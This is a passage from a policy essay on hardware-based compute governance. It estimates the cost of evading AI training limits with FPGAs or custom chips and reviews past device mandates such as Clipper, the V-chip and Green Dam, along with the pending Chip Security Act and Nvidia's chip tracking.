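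The estimates are probably too favourable to the alternatives. Few FPGA designs keep every multiplier busy at full speed, and connecting dozens of chips wastes time. The first TPU read its memory at only 34 gigabytes a second, so about 100 of them would match the H100's memory speed. Memory speed limited four of the six applications that Jouppi and colleagues tested, even though the models were tiny by current standards.

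The low production cost of the 28-nanometre chips for running models is plausible because a chip's price can be far above the cost of making it. eeNews Europe's *AI report compares 5nm and earlier node wafer costs* describes a model from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) in which designing, making and packaging a large 5-nanometre chip costs $426. Memory and Nvidia's profit account for much of the H100's price. A project that made its own chips would avoid paying that profit but would have to cover the whole design cost.

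Electricity for the 44 training chips would also cost about $10,800 a year at ten cents a kilowatt-hour, compared with about $600 for the H100. CSET's *AI Chips: What They Are and Why They Matter* (2020) similarly found that using older AI chips made overall costs at least ten times higher, mainly because of the energy they use.

*Defying Moore* argues that old factories are less of a handicap than this suggests. In its simulations, a 12-nanometre chip designed for AI could outperform an H100. Moving the same design from 12 to 3 nanometres would speed up typical AI work by at most 2.9 times, because smaller circuits would not make memory faster. If so, clever design could make up for much of an older process's disadvantage. But the chip exists only in simulation, and a 12-nanometre process fits far more circuitry into the same area than a 28-nanometre one.

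### One slow processor or thousands of chips?

Nobody can completely prevent people from running unlicensed programs. A 100-megahertz processor can encrypt messages much faster than anyone can type them, and someone could build one on a cheap FPGA or have it made in a shared production run. Even closing every chip factory would not stop people from making processors. Hobbyists have built a working copy of the 6502, the processor in the Apple II, from thousands of individual transistors, although it runs at only about a twentieth of the original's speed.

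A ban could still affect most people, because they would not go to this trouble. It would also work better against AI models than against encryption. A model with a billion parameters needs about two billion operations to produce each token, so a processor performing 100 million operations a second would take about 20 seconds per token.

Escaping a limit on large AI training is much harder. The hidden project in the earlier tampering example used 2,000 gaming cards, equivalent to about 400 H100s, to perform 10²⁴ operations in 58 days. At the rates in the table, it would instead need:

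| Hardware | Number | Power | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| FPGA cards | 20,000 | 3.8 megawatts | $190 million |
| 28-nanometre training chips | 17,600 | 4.9 megawatts | $68 million, including design |

Either option costs more than the earlier estimates for gaming cards, which were $4 million without controls and at most $50 million with them. The project would therefore buy old cards if it could, and would make its own chips only if it had a lot of money and no easier source. A state is much more likely to be in that position than a small group. The extra power use would also make the site easier to find.

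These costs assume that the amount of computation needed for a dangerous model stays fixed. If it fell by a factor of 100, the same project would need about 200 FPGA cards, at a cost of $1.9 million. Custom chips would still require the $50 million design, so FPGAs would become the cheaper option while both were still far too expensive for a hobbyist.

### Licensing factories and design tools

Koopmanschap and Barten expect the tracking of new AI chips to keep working as the threshold falls, but they argue that controls on the factories will weaken. At present, nobody could secretly build a plant for frontier AI chips, because it would be too large and complex. If simpler chips became powerful enough to be used to break the rules, a secret plant would become feasible.

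Koopmanschap and Barten expect regulators to lose track of computers before they lose track of chip plants, because a secret plant would be larger and easier to find than the hidden computers its chips would supply. They suggest tracking chip-making equipment as well, which would make a secret plant harder to build.

The argument is convincing for secret plants, but an existing plant could make uncontrolled chips alongside its ordinary work. If each wafer yielded 50 working training chips, 17,600 chips would take 352 wafers, about eight hours of normal output for a plant that processes 30,000 wafers a month. Inspectors would need to account for almost every wafer at every plant, including plants in countries with little interest in helping them.

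As a last resort, Koopmanschap and Barten would halt production at any factory that regulators cannot track. Halting a few frontier plants would mainly affect AI companies, but halting older plants would affect nearly everyone. In 2021, the consulting firm AlixPartners estimated that the chip shortage would cause carmakers to build 7.7 million fewer vehicles that year, often because they lacked cheap chips made with older processes.

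A licensed factory would also have to check what its customers were making. TSMC alone made almost 12,000 different products in 2024. A large AI accelerator is fairly easy to recognise because much of it consists of repeated arithmetic circuits. In Google's first TPU, the matrix multiplier took up about a quarter of the chip. A small microcontroller core would be easier to hide. Its 12,000 gates would take up roughly 0.01 square millimetres at 28 nanometres, which is one ten-thousandth of the area of a 100-square-millimetre chip. Factory licensing is therefore a reasonable way to limit uncontrolled accelerators, but it would not reliably prevent every uncontrolled processor from being made.

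Restricting design software would also hinder the production of advanced chips more than simpler ones. Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens supply most of the tools for advanced chips. In May 2025, the US government restricted sales of these tools to China, then lifted the restrictions in July. A design team that lost access would struggle to produce a competitive accelerator. But free tools such as OpenROAD can turn a processor design into a layout for an older factory, and nobody can withdraw the copies people have downloaded.

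### Locking FPGAs

Many FPGAs can already reject a configuration file that lacks a valid signature. The company that builds the FPGA into a product normally holds the key and uses it to prevent copying and tampering. If the scheme covered all computing devices, a regulator could hold the key instead.

Engineers often load many versions of a design in one day while looking for a fault, and would need a signature for each. Automatic approval would be quick, but the software would have to recognise a processor among millions of connections. Many legitimate circuits, like processors, read a list of steps from memory and carry them out. A filter strict enough to catch a disguised processor would therefore also reject motor controllers and network equipment.

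A rule covering only the largest FPGAs seems more practical. AMD and Altera make most of them, the buyers are mainly companies, and US export controls already cover some high-end models. Manufacturers could register the cards and require a licence for large groups of them, without inspecting every configuration file. This would make the 20,000-card project much harder to hide, but it would not stop anyone from building a slow processor on a $20 FPGA.

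### Refusing network access

A network could require every device to prove that it contained an approved processor. As with old devices, this would hamper training over the internet but not training on a cluster in one building. It would also cut off laboratories, students and hobbyists with legitimate reasons to build their own processors, unless someone approved each processor.

An uncontrolled processor can also use an approved device's connection. Someone could encrypt a message on an FPGA, copy it to a licensed phone and send it as an ordinary file. The transmission would pass the network's checks because the phone is valid. To prevent this, the phone would have to block every file it could not interpret, including encrypted backups, business records and many files from software unknown to the phone's maker.

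## What happened when governments required controls in general-purpose devices?

Several governments have tried to put a control in every new phone, PC or audio recorder, though none has required one in every processor. Most of these attempts failed, one within a week. The controls that lasted placed little burden on device owners, and determined users could easily get round them.

### The Clipper chip, 1993 to 1996

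The Clinton administration announced the Clipper chip in April 1993. It wanted makers of secure telephones to encrypt calls with the chip, so that police with a warrant could still listen. The February 1994 federal standard was voluntary for companies, and the government tried to create a market by buying the phones.

The control was in the hardware. The National Security Agency designed the encryption method and kept it secret, and each chip contained its own permanent 80-bit key. Two government bodies, the National Institute of Standards and Technology and a division of the Treasury, each held part of that key, and neither part was any use alone. A wiretap would have worked like this:

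1. At the start of a call, the chip encrypted the call's temporary key with its permanent key. It sent the result to the other phone in a block of data that also held its serial number and a 16-bit checksum.
2. The police recorded the call and read the serial number, using a key common to all the chips.
3. The two government bodies supplied their parts of that chip's permanent key.
4. The police combined the parts, recovered the temporary key and decrypted the call.

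The receiving chip would decrypt a call only if the block had a valid checksum. In 1994, Matt Blaze of AT&T Bell Laboratories showed that users could forge the block. A 16-bit checksum has only 65,536 possible values, so a computer trying random blocks would find one that passed in about 42 minutes on average. The chip would then encrypt normally, but the police would find no usable key in the block. The delay was too long for most phone calls, though it mattered less for stored files or email.

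Few people needed this trick, because they could buy or download encryption that had no back door. In a 1994 Time and CNN poll, 80% of Americans opposed the Clipper chip once they knew what it did. AT&T's Clipper unit cost over $1,000, and foreign customers had no reason to buy a phone that the US government could tap. The government remained the main buyer, and by 1996 officials were pursuing other plans. Since Clipper was never compulsory, its failure is weak evidence of what would happen if every rival product had the same control.

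### Digital audio recorders and the exception for computers

Record companies had spent years fighting digital audio tape, which could make perfect copies of a CD, when Congress passed the Audio Home Recording Act of 1992. The Act required digital audio recorders sold to consumers to include a control called serial copy management. A short code in the digital signal showed whether the music was protected and whether it came from an original. The recorder would copy an original and mark the copy, but would not copy anything already marked.

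Nobody held a key, because the code was not encrypted. Small companies sold boxes that removed it, although the Act banned them.

The Act passed because it offered something to each side. Record companies and musicians received a royalty of 2% of each recorder's wholesale price, usually capped at $8, and 3% on blank tapes and discs. Manufacturers could sell recorders and owners could make private copies without being sued.

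The Act is still in force, but the computer soon made it almost irrelevant. In 1998, Diamond Multimedia released the Rio, a portable player that held about an hour of music copied from a PC. The record companies sued because the Rio had no copy control. In June 1999, a federal appeals court ruled that the Rio was not a digital audio recording device under the Act, because it copied from a hard drive, which holds programs and other data as well as music. The court added that the Act did not cover computers either, because recording music is not their primary purpose. Napster, a program for sharing music files over the internet, appeared the same month.

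### The Hollings bill and the broadcast flag

In March 2002, Senator Ernest Hollings introduced the Consumer Broadband and Digital Television Promotion Act, which would have banned the sale of any "digital media device" without approved copy protection. The bill defined such devices as any hardware or software that could reproduce, convert or retrieve copyrighted works in digital form. That definition would have included nearly every computer, so the bill is the closest of these cases to a universal control.

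The bill did not specify where the control would be located or who would hold any keys. Manufacturers, copyright owners and consumer groups would have had about a year to agree on a standard. If they failed, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates American broadcasting and telecoms, would have chosen one.

Disney and other film studios supported the bill, while Intel and much of the computer industry opposed it. Intel executive Leslie Vadasz told a Senate committee that such a mandate would damage the industry and slow innovation. The bill never reached a vote. It would have imposed costs on an industry much larger than the one it was meant to protect, and nobody offered computer makers anything in return.

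The FCC tried a narrower version in November 2003. It required digital television receivers made from July 2005, including tuner cards for PCs, to recognise a "broadcast flag", an unencrypted marker in the television signal. A receiver that found the flag could pass the programme on only through approved copy-protection systems, whose owners would control the keys.

A federal appeals court struck down the FCC's broadcast flag order in May 2005, eight weeks before it was due to take effect. The American Library Association and other groups had argued that Congress gave the FCC power over broadcasts, but not over what a receiver does after the broadcast ends. The court agreed, and Congress never granted that authority. The court did not consider whether the flag was a good idea, so the case is mainly evidence about legal authority.

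### China's Green Dam order of 2009

In May 2009, China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology ordered PC makers to supply a program called Green Dam Youth Escort with every new PC from 1 July. The program blocked pornography, and researchers soon found that it also blocked some political material. It ran as ordinary software on Windows. Parents could set a password, but the two Chinese companies that developed the program controlled its blocklists. The government had paid them 41.7 million yuan, about $6 million, for a year's licence.

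The order became widely known in early June. Within days, researchers at the University of Michigan reported that less than 12 hours of testing had revealed flaws that let any website a Green Dam user visited take control of the PC. An American company, Solid Oak Software, accused the developers of copying its code. US officials told China that the order might break trade rules, and many Chinese users mocked or condemned the software.

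The ministry postponed the requirement on 30 June, hours before the deadline. In August, the minister said that the order would apply only to schools, internet cafés and other public places. China already censored the internet through its networks, so it could give up the control on home PCs without losing much. Even so, a government with few formal limits on its power had backed down over a control that many people could see and test.

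### India's phone app, required for less than a week

India's Department of Telecommunications issued a similar order for phones on 28 November 2025. It gave manufacturers 90 days to install the government's Sanchar Saathi app on every new phone, and required them to add it to unsold phones through software updates. The app had to be easy to see when the owner first used the phone, and nobody could disable or restrict its functions.

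The app lets people check whether a phone is genuine, block one that is lost or stolen, and report fraud. The government controls the app and its database. About 14 million people had already downloaded it by choice, and officials said it had helped recover hundreds of thousands of phones.

The order became public on 1 December. Opposition politicians called it a tool for surveillance, and Reuters reported that Apple did not plan to comply. The telecoms minister then said that owners could delete the app, which was hard to reconcile with the order. On 3 December, the government withdrew the requirement, saying that people were adopting the app quickly enough without it.

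The timing suggests that the protests and the prospect of a dispute with Apple mattered more than the official reason, though that reason is plausible, since 600,000 people had signed up in one day. Unlike Clipper or Intel's processor serial number, Sanchar Saathi offered owners a real benefit, but they were still unwilling to accept a government app that they could not remove.

### California's age signals

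California's Digital Age Assurance Act (AB 1043) applies to almost as many kinds of device as the Hollings bill, but requires much less of them. When someone sets up a device, the operating system must prompt for the main user's age or date of birth. It then places the user in one of four age groups: under 13, 13 to 15, 16 to 17, or 18 and over. An app's developer can request the user's age group when a person downloads or opens the app, and the law then treats the developer as knowing the user's age range.

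The control is in the operating system, and it has no secret key because it does not verify the answer. A California State Assembly summary says the operating system may send only the minimum information needed. Penalties reach $2,500 per affected child for negligence and $7,500 for intentional violations.

Both houses of California's legislature passed the law unanimously, 76 to 0 and 38 to 0, according to Tom's Hardware's *California introduces age verification law for all operating systems*. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it in October 2025 but asked for changes, partly because families share devices. The law's definition of an operating system provider also included volunteer projects that distribute versions of Linux, many of which have no central accounts or lawyers.

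A second law, AB 1856, dealt with several of these complaints. Its text, on LegiScan's *California AB1856* (2026), excludes anyone who distributes an operating system under a licence that lets people copy, redistribute and modify it. Mondaq's *California Passes Suite Of Bills Advancing Child Online-safety Push* (2026) reports that Newsom signed it on 10 September 2026, and that it limits the duty to systems with an account setup feature. In July, legislators dropped the idea of also passing the age signal on to browsers and websites. Alajaji (2026) welcomed this change on behalf of the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, in *California Steps Back From Dangerous Expansion of its Age-Gating Law*.

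As of December 2026, the law is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. *New York and California Age Gating Rules Go Into Effect* (Alajaji, 2026) still gave that date in late November. Devices already in use by then have until 1 July (Mynavi News, *カリフォルニア州、LinuxをOSの「年齢確認義務」から除外へ*, 2026). Google, Meta and TikTok sued California in November over AB 1709, a separate law on addictive features in social media (Los Angeles Times, *Social media companies sue California over new law restricting use for children*, 2026).

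AB 1043 has got this far largely because it is cheap and easy to satisfy. Critics point out in Biometric Update's *App store age brackets power California age assurance law* (2026) that a 15-year-old who wants adult content can claim to be 18. Even so, California gave this weak age signal a second use before the first had begun. According to Biometric Update's *California child-safety laws expand age checks to addictive feeds, AI chatbots*, AB 1709 requires social media platforms to check a user's age through AB 1043 before they turn on addictive features. AB 1856 limits further uses by forbidding anyone to request the signal unless a law requires them to.

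### Printers that refuse to make guns

New York and California have also passed laws meant to stop 3D printers from making gun parts. Reports to federal authorities of privately made guns recovered in crimes rose from about 1,600 in 2017 to almost 27,500 in 2023, although the federal count does not show how many were 3D-printed. The Los Angeles Times' *In California and New York, a push to take aim at guns* (2026) reports these figures and describes the proposed control. Before each job, software would compare the design with a library of gun parts and reject it if it was too similar to one of them.

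The check for forbidden designs could run in the printer's hardware, firmware or other built-in software. New York allows the state to maintain the library of these designs, while California has not decided who would maintain one.

Neither state requires the check yet. New York's rule is part of a budget law signed on 27 May 2026 (LegiScan, *NY S09005*, 2026). A working group must first study whether the technology is feasible. If it is, the state has nine months from the group's recommendations to set performance standards (Public.Law, *N.Y. Executive Law Section 837-AA*). The requirement would not begin before 2029.

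California's law, AB 2047, may never take effect. Newsom signed it on 26 September 2026, and GovBuddy's *AB 2047* (2026) reproduces the final text:

1. From July 2027 at the latest, the state's Department of Justice must check every three months whether ASTM International, a private standards organisation, has published a standard for blocking gun designs.
2. If a standard exists and shows that blocking is technically feasible, the department has 24 months to publish its own requirements.
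3. One year later, it becomes illegal to sell a printer that does not meet them.
4. If there is no standard by 1 July 2029, the department can stop checking.

If the department found a suitable standard in July 2027 and took the full 24 months, the sales ban would begin in mid-2030. If it did not find one until mid-2029, the ban could begin as late as mid-2032. Printers that people already own are exempt.

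Earlier drafts of California's 3D printer law were much stronger. CalMatters' *AB 2047* (2026) shows that they included state certification of the detection software, a public list of approved printers and a new crime of disabling the check to make guns. Another draft had civil penalties of up to $25,000 per violation, according to *California Signs 3D Printer Gun-Blocking Bill Into Law* (2026). Legislators removed all of these provisions, but they also removed an exemption for industrial printers, which made the final law broader in that respect.

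The technical objection to firearm screening in 3D printers resembles the problem of recognising AI training on a home computer. In 3D Printing Industry's *Adafruit Warns of Flaws in the New Firearm Screening Bills*, Adafruit, which makes open-source electronics, argues that software cannot reliably identify a gun from shapes alone because tubes, brackets and blocks have many other uses. TechRadar's *California will force 3D printer makers to block firearm printing* explains that a user could also evade screening by changing a part's dimensions or printing it in several pieces. The same article quotes the EFF as saying the technology will never work as intended.

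Washington State has considered a stricter rule that would require 3D printers to resist tampering by users with significant technical skill. TechRadar groups this proposal with a Colorado bill and reports that neither state had adopted a comparable requirement by October 2026. The Colorado bill may not be comparable, because Thubron's *Colorado bill could criminalize possessing 3D gun files, not just printing them* describes restrictions on design files and on how people use printers, but no control built into the printer.

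If California or New York eventually imposes its rule, the effects could reach other states. According to Syracuse Law Review's *“Blueprint Blocking” is New York’s New Battleground Against Ghost Guns*, manufacturers would probably put the same check in printers for every market because the two states have such large economies.

### Two controls that lasted

The V-chip lets parents block television programmes by their rating. Congress required it in the Telecommunications Act of 1996, and from January 2000 every new television in the United States with a screen of 13 inches or more had to include it. Broadcasters rate their own programmes and send the rating with the signal. The chip compares the rating with a limit that a parent has set and protected with a code, so only the household can change the limit.

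The V-chip cost manufacturers little, because the rating travels in the same part of the signal as closed captions, which televisions already had to decode. It does nothing until somebody switches it on, and most parents never have. The Kaiser Family Foundation, a health research charity, found that 7% of parents had used the V-chip in 2001 and 16% in 2007. In 2001, more than half of the parents who owned a television with a V-chip did not know they had one. Most of those who used it found it useful. The mandate has lasted more than 25 years but has had little effect on what most children watch.

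Banknote detection has lasted about as long. Many colour copiers refuse to copy a note when they recognise a pattern of small rings printed on it, which the Cambridge researcher Markus Kuhn described publicly in 2002. Image editors such as Adobe Photoshop use a different method, supplied by a group of central banks that keeps the details secret. Adobe had not told its customers about it, and users discovered it in January 2004 when Photoshop refused to open scans of banknotes.

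Manufacturers agreed to include the control on copying money, and no general law in the United States or the European Union requires it, so it is a poor example of a mandate. It is still a useful example of a restriction that people tolerate. Some designers and artists complained, but most people never encounter it because they never try to copy money.

The effect of this detection on counterfeiting is hard to measure. The US Secret Service said that about 60% of the counterfeit money recovered in the country in 2013 came from inkjet and laser printers, compared with less than 1% in 1995. The detection did not stop people from printing fake notes at home. They might have printed many more without it, since colour printers became cheap and common over the same years, but nobody has published a reliable estimate of the difference.

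### What the lasting controls had in common

| Control and result | Breadth | Visibility to the user | Who gained | Cost | Ease of avoidance | Legal basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clipper chip: abandoned | Secure phones | Well publicised, but silent in use | Police and intelligence agencies | Over $1,000 per phone unit | Easy: use other encryption | Voluntary federal standard |
| Audio copy control: still law, little used | Digital audio recorders | Noticed when a second copy failed | Record companies, manufacturers and owners | A royalty, usually up to $8 | Easy: use a computer | Act of Congress |
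| Hollings bill: never passed | Nearly all digital devices and much software | Would have blocked some copying | Film and music companies | Unknown, probably large | Unknown, as it had no design | Proposed act |
| Broadcast flag: struck down | Digital television receivers | Would have limited sharing of recordings | Broadcasters and studios | Probably small per device | Fairly easy: keep an old receiver | FCC order without authority |
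| Green Dam: dropped for home PCs | All new PCs in China | Obvious | The state, the developers and some parents | About $6 million for a year | Easy: remove it | Ministry order |
| Sanchar Saathi: withdrawn | All new phones in India | Obvious | The state and victims of theft or fraud | Small | Hard under the original order | Department order |
| California age signals: due January 2027 | Most phones and PCs | One question at setup | Parents and regulators | Mostly software work | Easy: give a false age | State law |
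| Printer gun-blocking: not yet required | New 3D printers | Noticed when a job fails | Police and the public, if it works | Unknown | Probably easy: alter the design | State laws with conditions |
| V-chip: in force | Most televisions | An optional menu | Parents | Very small | Off unless a parent turns it on | Act of Congress |
| Banknote detection: in use | Colour copiers and some image software | Noticed only when copying money | Central banks | Small | Easy: use other software | Voluntary agreement |

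The V-chip and banknote detection were cheap and did not affect the rest of the device, so manufacturers had little reason to oppose them. The three broadest measures whose outcomes are known, the Hollings bill, Green Dam and Sanchar Saathi, all failed. AB 1043 will be a useful test of whether a broad measure can succeed if it requires very little.

Legal basis also seems to matter. The two federal mandates that Congress passed are still law, while all four schemes that relied on an official standard or order collapsed. A statute protects a control from the kind of challenge that ended the broadcast flag. But a bill usually passes only after its supporters have won over or outvoted the affected industries, and that support might have kept the control alive without a statute. The Chip Security Act would provide a statutory basis if it passed. Microsoft made security modules a requirement for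 Windows 11 without needing a law.

Every control in the table that has lasted is easy to avoid, which probably helped it survive but also limited what it could achieve. Visibility does not explain which controls lasted, since the V-chip is an open menu option, banknote detection is hidden, and both are still in use. A benefit to the owner is not enough to make a control last, as Sanchar Saathi shows.

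Ten chosen cases cannot prove any of this. Leave out the two unfinished ones and count the V-chip and banknote detection as the only successes among the other eight. There are 28 ways to pick two cases from eight, so a feature that two of them share at random has a one in 28 chance of matching the successes exactly. With six unrelated features to compare, the chance that at least one matches by luck is about 20%:

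**1 − (27 ÷ 28)⁶ ≈ 20%**

The choice of cases is also biased, because public fights leave more of a record than quiet compliance. Two other American mandates from the 1990s show how much this could matter. The Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act of 1994 required phone companies to make their networks easy to tap. Like Clipper, it mainly benefited the police, yet it is still in force. However, the control is in the companies' equipment, and Congress authorised $500 million to help pay for it. The FCC also required mobile networks to locate emergency calls, and people accepted a location function in their phones for that purpose. Carriers that chose to locate calls through the handset had to get suitable phones to 95% of their customers by the end of 2005.

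None of these mandates would have made a whole device stop working when a permission expired. They are therefore only indirect evidence of how people would respond to a usage licence, which imposes far more on an owner than a V-chip or a question about age.

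## How could controls spread from exported AI chips to every processor?

The Chip Security Act, the hardware control closest to becoming law, covers only AI accelerators sold abroad. It would require evidence that nobody had diverted these chips to a banned destination, but it would not stop a diverted chip from working. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 42 to 0 in March 2026, according to The Lobby's *Chip Security Act*.

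Supporters of the Chip Security Act want to pass it as part of the annual defence bill. By mid-October, the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a version of that bill, and *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) compares the two. The Senate's version includes the Chip Security Act, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill*. It also includes the AI Overwatch Act, which would give Congress more say over chip exports, and the Match Act, which would press allies to stop selling chipmaking equipment to China.

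The final text was still unsettled in early December. The White House had commented on some of the measures without endorsing them. Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) reports that Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, signalled his support for the first time on 3 December. In Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales*, the head of an advocacy group gives at least a couple of the measures up to a 65% chance of passing. Darrell West of the Brookings Institution adds that Trump would have to sign almost anything attached to the defence bill.

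The scandal in Marketplace's headline began on 29 October, when the New York Times reported that US intelligence officials believed a former executive of Megaspeed was working for China and had a close relationship with Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). Megaspeed, a Singapore company that buys Nvidia's chips, already faced allegations of helping to supply restricted chips to China. Beijing rejects the spying claim, and Megaspeed says it complies with export law.

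### What the Act would cover

Representative Bill Huizenga, a Republican sponsor, offered a version of the Act as an addition to the House defence bill in June 2026. Huizenga's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026) sets this timetable, counted from the day the Act becomes law:

1. Within 210 days, the Commerce Department reports to Congress on which mechanisms it plans to propose.
2. Within 270 days, it publishes draft rules.
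3. Within a year, every covered chip that someone exports, or moves between or within foreign countries, must have a mechanism that can show whether anyone has illegally diverted it.
4. Within two years, and then annually for three years, the department considers "enhanced" mechanisms. It may require them up to two years after completing an assessment.

The evidence does not have to come from the chip. Commerce could accept periodic inspections of the customer's site, signed statements from an American company that still controls the chips, or timed messages to a trusted server. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, objects that "periodic" inspections need not be random, so an owner could hide evidence before the inspectors arrive. Rehman, who claims no legal expertise, also points out that the bill originally allowed 180 days for the main requirement and now allows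 a year. Under the new deadlines, stronger mechanisms might not arrive until about four years after the Act passes.

The amendment defines covered chips by their export classification, starting with category 3A090. Since October 2023 that category has included Nvidia's fastest gaming cards, such as the RTX 4090. But the amendment excludes anything not designed or marketed for data centres, along with ordinary central processors and network switches. It also requires Commerce to keep updating the definition so that it covers only data-centre products. Commerce therefore could not apply the Act to gaming cards, however fast, unless Congress changed the Act.

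The limit on shutting chips down is weaker. The amendment says that nothing in it directs Commerce to require a mechanism that may hinder a chip's functions, such as a kill switch, but it doesn't forbid one. Another clause preserves the department's other powers under export law, so Commerce could still try to make a licence check a condition of selling a chip abroad.

### Foster's licence plan

Representative Bill Foster, a Democratic sponsor, used to design chips as a physicist. Reuters' *US lawmaker targets Nvidia chip smuggling to China with new bill* (2025) describes his original plan to track exported chips and prevent chips from starting up without a proper licence. Foster acknowledged that the licence check would be technically harder.

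The Chip Security Act adopted only the tracking. In November 2026 Foster said he would introduce a stricter bill the following year. According to Infobae's account of his interview with MIT Technology Review, the bill would require every advanced processor to have a licence to operate and to verify that licence before connecting. If the bill passed in that form, American law would move from collecting evidence about chips to controlling whether they can operate.

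### The objections from industry and Beijing

In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, called the Act's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But according to Foster, in Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report Says* (2026), Nvidia's representatives privately responded "yeah, of course we can do this" but never put it in writing. Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment.

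The Straits Times' *Tougher curbs on AI chip sales to China likely* reports that the association has also objected to the cost. But Infobae reports that CSET, the Georgetown research centre, found in September that timed messages are the cheapest of the Act's options.

Nvidia's own products have made it harder to argue that such controls are infeasible. In December 2025, Nvidia planned to offer its location check as an optional software update, according to TRT World's *Nvidia developing chip location tech to curb AI processor smuggling* (2025). On 30 November 2026, Nvidia said that some foreign cloud companies specialising in AI would have to use a tracking tool called Fleet Intelligence. CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers* reports that the tool will verify the identity and location of their chips for Commerce Department audits.

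TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) explains how Fleet Intelligence works. An open-source program on each server reads data from the chips and sends it to a cloud service that Nvidia runs. On the two newest chip generations, attestation also confirms that the chips are genuine and that nobody has altered their configuration. Nvidia has given no start date for the requirement and has not explained how it will establish location during audits. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* says that Nvidia has not disclosed any penalties either. The tool covers more than 100,000 chips, about half a percent of the 20 million accelerators that the largest designers had shipped by the end of 2025.

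Nvidia's objection to remote shutdown is older and firmer. In July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned the company to explain alleged back doors in the H20, a slower AI chip designed to meet US limits on sales to China. Heise's *Nvidia working on tracking function for AI chips against smuggling* reports that the allegations covered tracking and remote shutdown. Nvidia replied that its chips had "no backdoors, no kill switches, no spyware" and that a kill switch would be "an open invitation to disaster".

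A tool that only reads data is consistent with that statement, but Foster's licence would not be. Software experts cited in The Decoder's *Nvidia develops location tracking for AI chips* say location checks don't have to weaken a chip's security. That may not satisfy a Chinese buyer, because Nvidia can sign new firmware after the sale, and the US government might order it to add a shutdown function that way.

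### From exported accelerators to every data centre

The demand for the narrowest controls, those on exported AI chips, comes from politicians of both parties who want to keep advanced chips from China. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 already lets the Commerce Department attach conditions to exports and to later transfers abroad.

A reseller with a base in Malaysia said he would gladly install Nvidia's fleet intelligence tool if it helped his customers get approval (Martin, 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*). He worried more about new Commerce Department rules that "could end up vilifying an entire region".

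Those rules, issued in November, require a licence to ship advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil. They are meant to stop Chinese companies from renting chips abroad that they can't legally import. According to ABP Live's *Nvidia Warns Customers Of Legal Trouble Over China's Access To AI Chips*, regulators have limited powers over such rentals, and a separate bill, the Remote Access Security Act, would extend them. The bill passed the House in January 2026 but had not passed the Senate. Regulators are therefore already extending controls from the sale of chips to their use, though still only abroad.

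Nvidia doesn't need an export licence to sell a chip to a data centre in Texas, so the Commerce Department has no licence to attach conditions to. The department can punish a seller who knowingly supplies a smuggler, but it can't tell an ordinary American buyer how to use the chip. Huizenga's amendment also doesn't cover products in the United States.

Congress could regulate domestic accelerators under its power over interstate commerce, but it would have to pass a new law. The president has some narrower powers. The Biden administration issued an order under the Defense Production Act of 1950 that required reports from companies training very large models, which is a much smaller demand than requiring chipmakers to redesign their chips. Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

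AI safety groups would support controls on domestic accelerators, and foreign governments might too. China is unlikely to accept treaty controls on its own data centres while American ones have none. Cloud companies and AI developers would probably resist, and the armed forces would want an exemption. A treaty could force the United States to adopt these controls, as could a disaster that investigators traced to a model trained in an American data centre.

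Controls could also spread without a new law if Nvidia required tracking in its domestic sales contracts, as it now does for some foreign customers. According to a headline from Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*, official partner status in the region requires joining a monitoring programme. Because Nvidia supplies most of the market, it can impose by contract a control that Commerce has no power to order. Customers could avoid these terms by turning to AMD or Google, unless those companies adopted them too.

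### From data centres to gaming cards

Effective controls on accelerators could lead to calls for controls on gaming cards. If smugglers could no longer get data-centre chips, they would buy more of the fastest gaming cards, which Huizenga's amendment exempts. A manufacturer could also sell nearly the same chip as a workstation card and market it to designers. Congress would then face pressure to close these gaps. This route seems more likely than a sudden decision to regulate home computers, because each step would look like a fix to an existing rule.

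Discovering a large hidden training run on gaming cards would greatly strengthen the case for controlling them. Intelligence agencies and treaty inspectors would want controls, while gamers, universities, film studios and privacy groups would oppose them. Nvidia would have mixed interests, since restricting AI work on gaming cards might push some customers towards its more expensive chips.

The US government already has most of the power it needs to control exported gaming cards, but it would need a new law to cover cards sold in the United States. Location checks on those cards would also raise a constitutional question. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court ruled that police generally need a warrant to obtain a week or more of a person's phone location records from a mobile company. A rule that made every home computer report its location to the government would invite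 a similar challenge. An offline licence that sent no data back would be easier to defend, although it would interfere more with the device.

### From gaming cards to everything

Microcontrollers have so little computing power that hardly anyone would demand a control in every processor to limit AI training. Even if someone used a laptop to cause a catastrophe, a legislature would have little reason to regulate more than PCs and phones. A government would more plausibly mandate controls in devices like thermostats for another purpose, such as cybersecurity, and add an AI rule later.

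The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act, due to apply in full from December 2027, sets security requirements for almost every product with digital elements, from baby monitors to microcontrollers with security functions. Manufacturers must protect devices against unauthorised access and supply security updates. The law is meant to protect owners, and it does not require a licence to compute or give officials a key. But it will encourage manufacturers to put secure boot and signed updates into cheap devices that now have neither, and a usage licence would need both.

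Nearly every industry that makes or uses electronics would oppose a universal licence. Opposition from the computer industry alone was enough to defeat the Hollings bill. Carmakers, hospitals, farmers and phone companies would also have the same reason to object to a universal licence, and its supporters could offer them little in return.

### Why one country's mandate would not be enough

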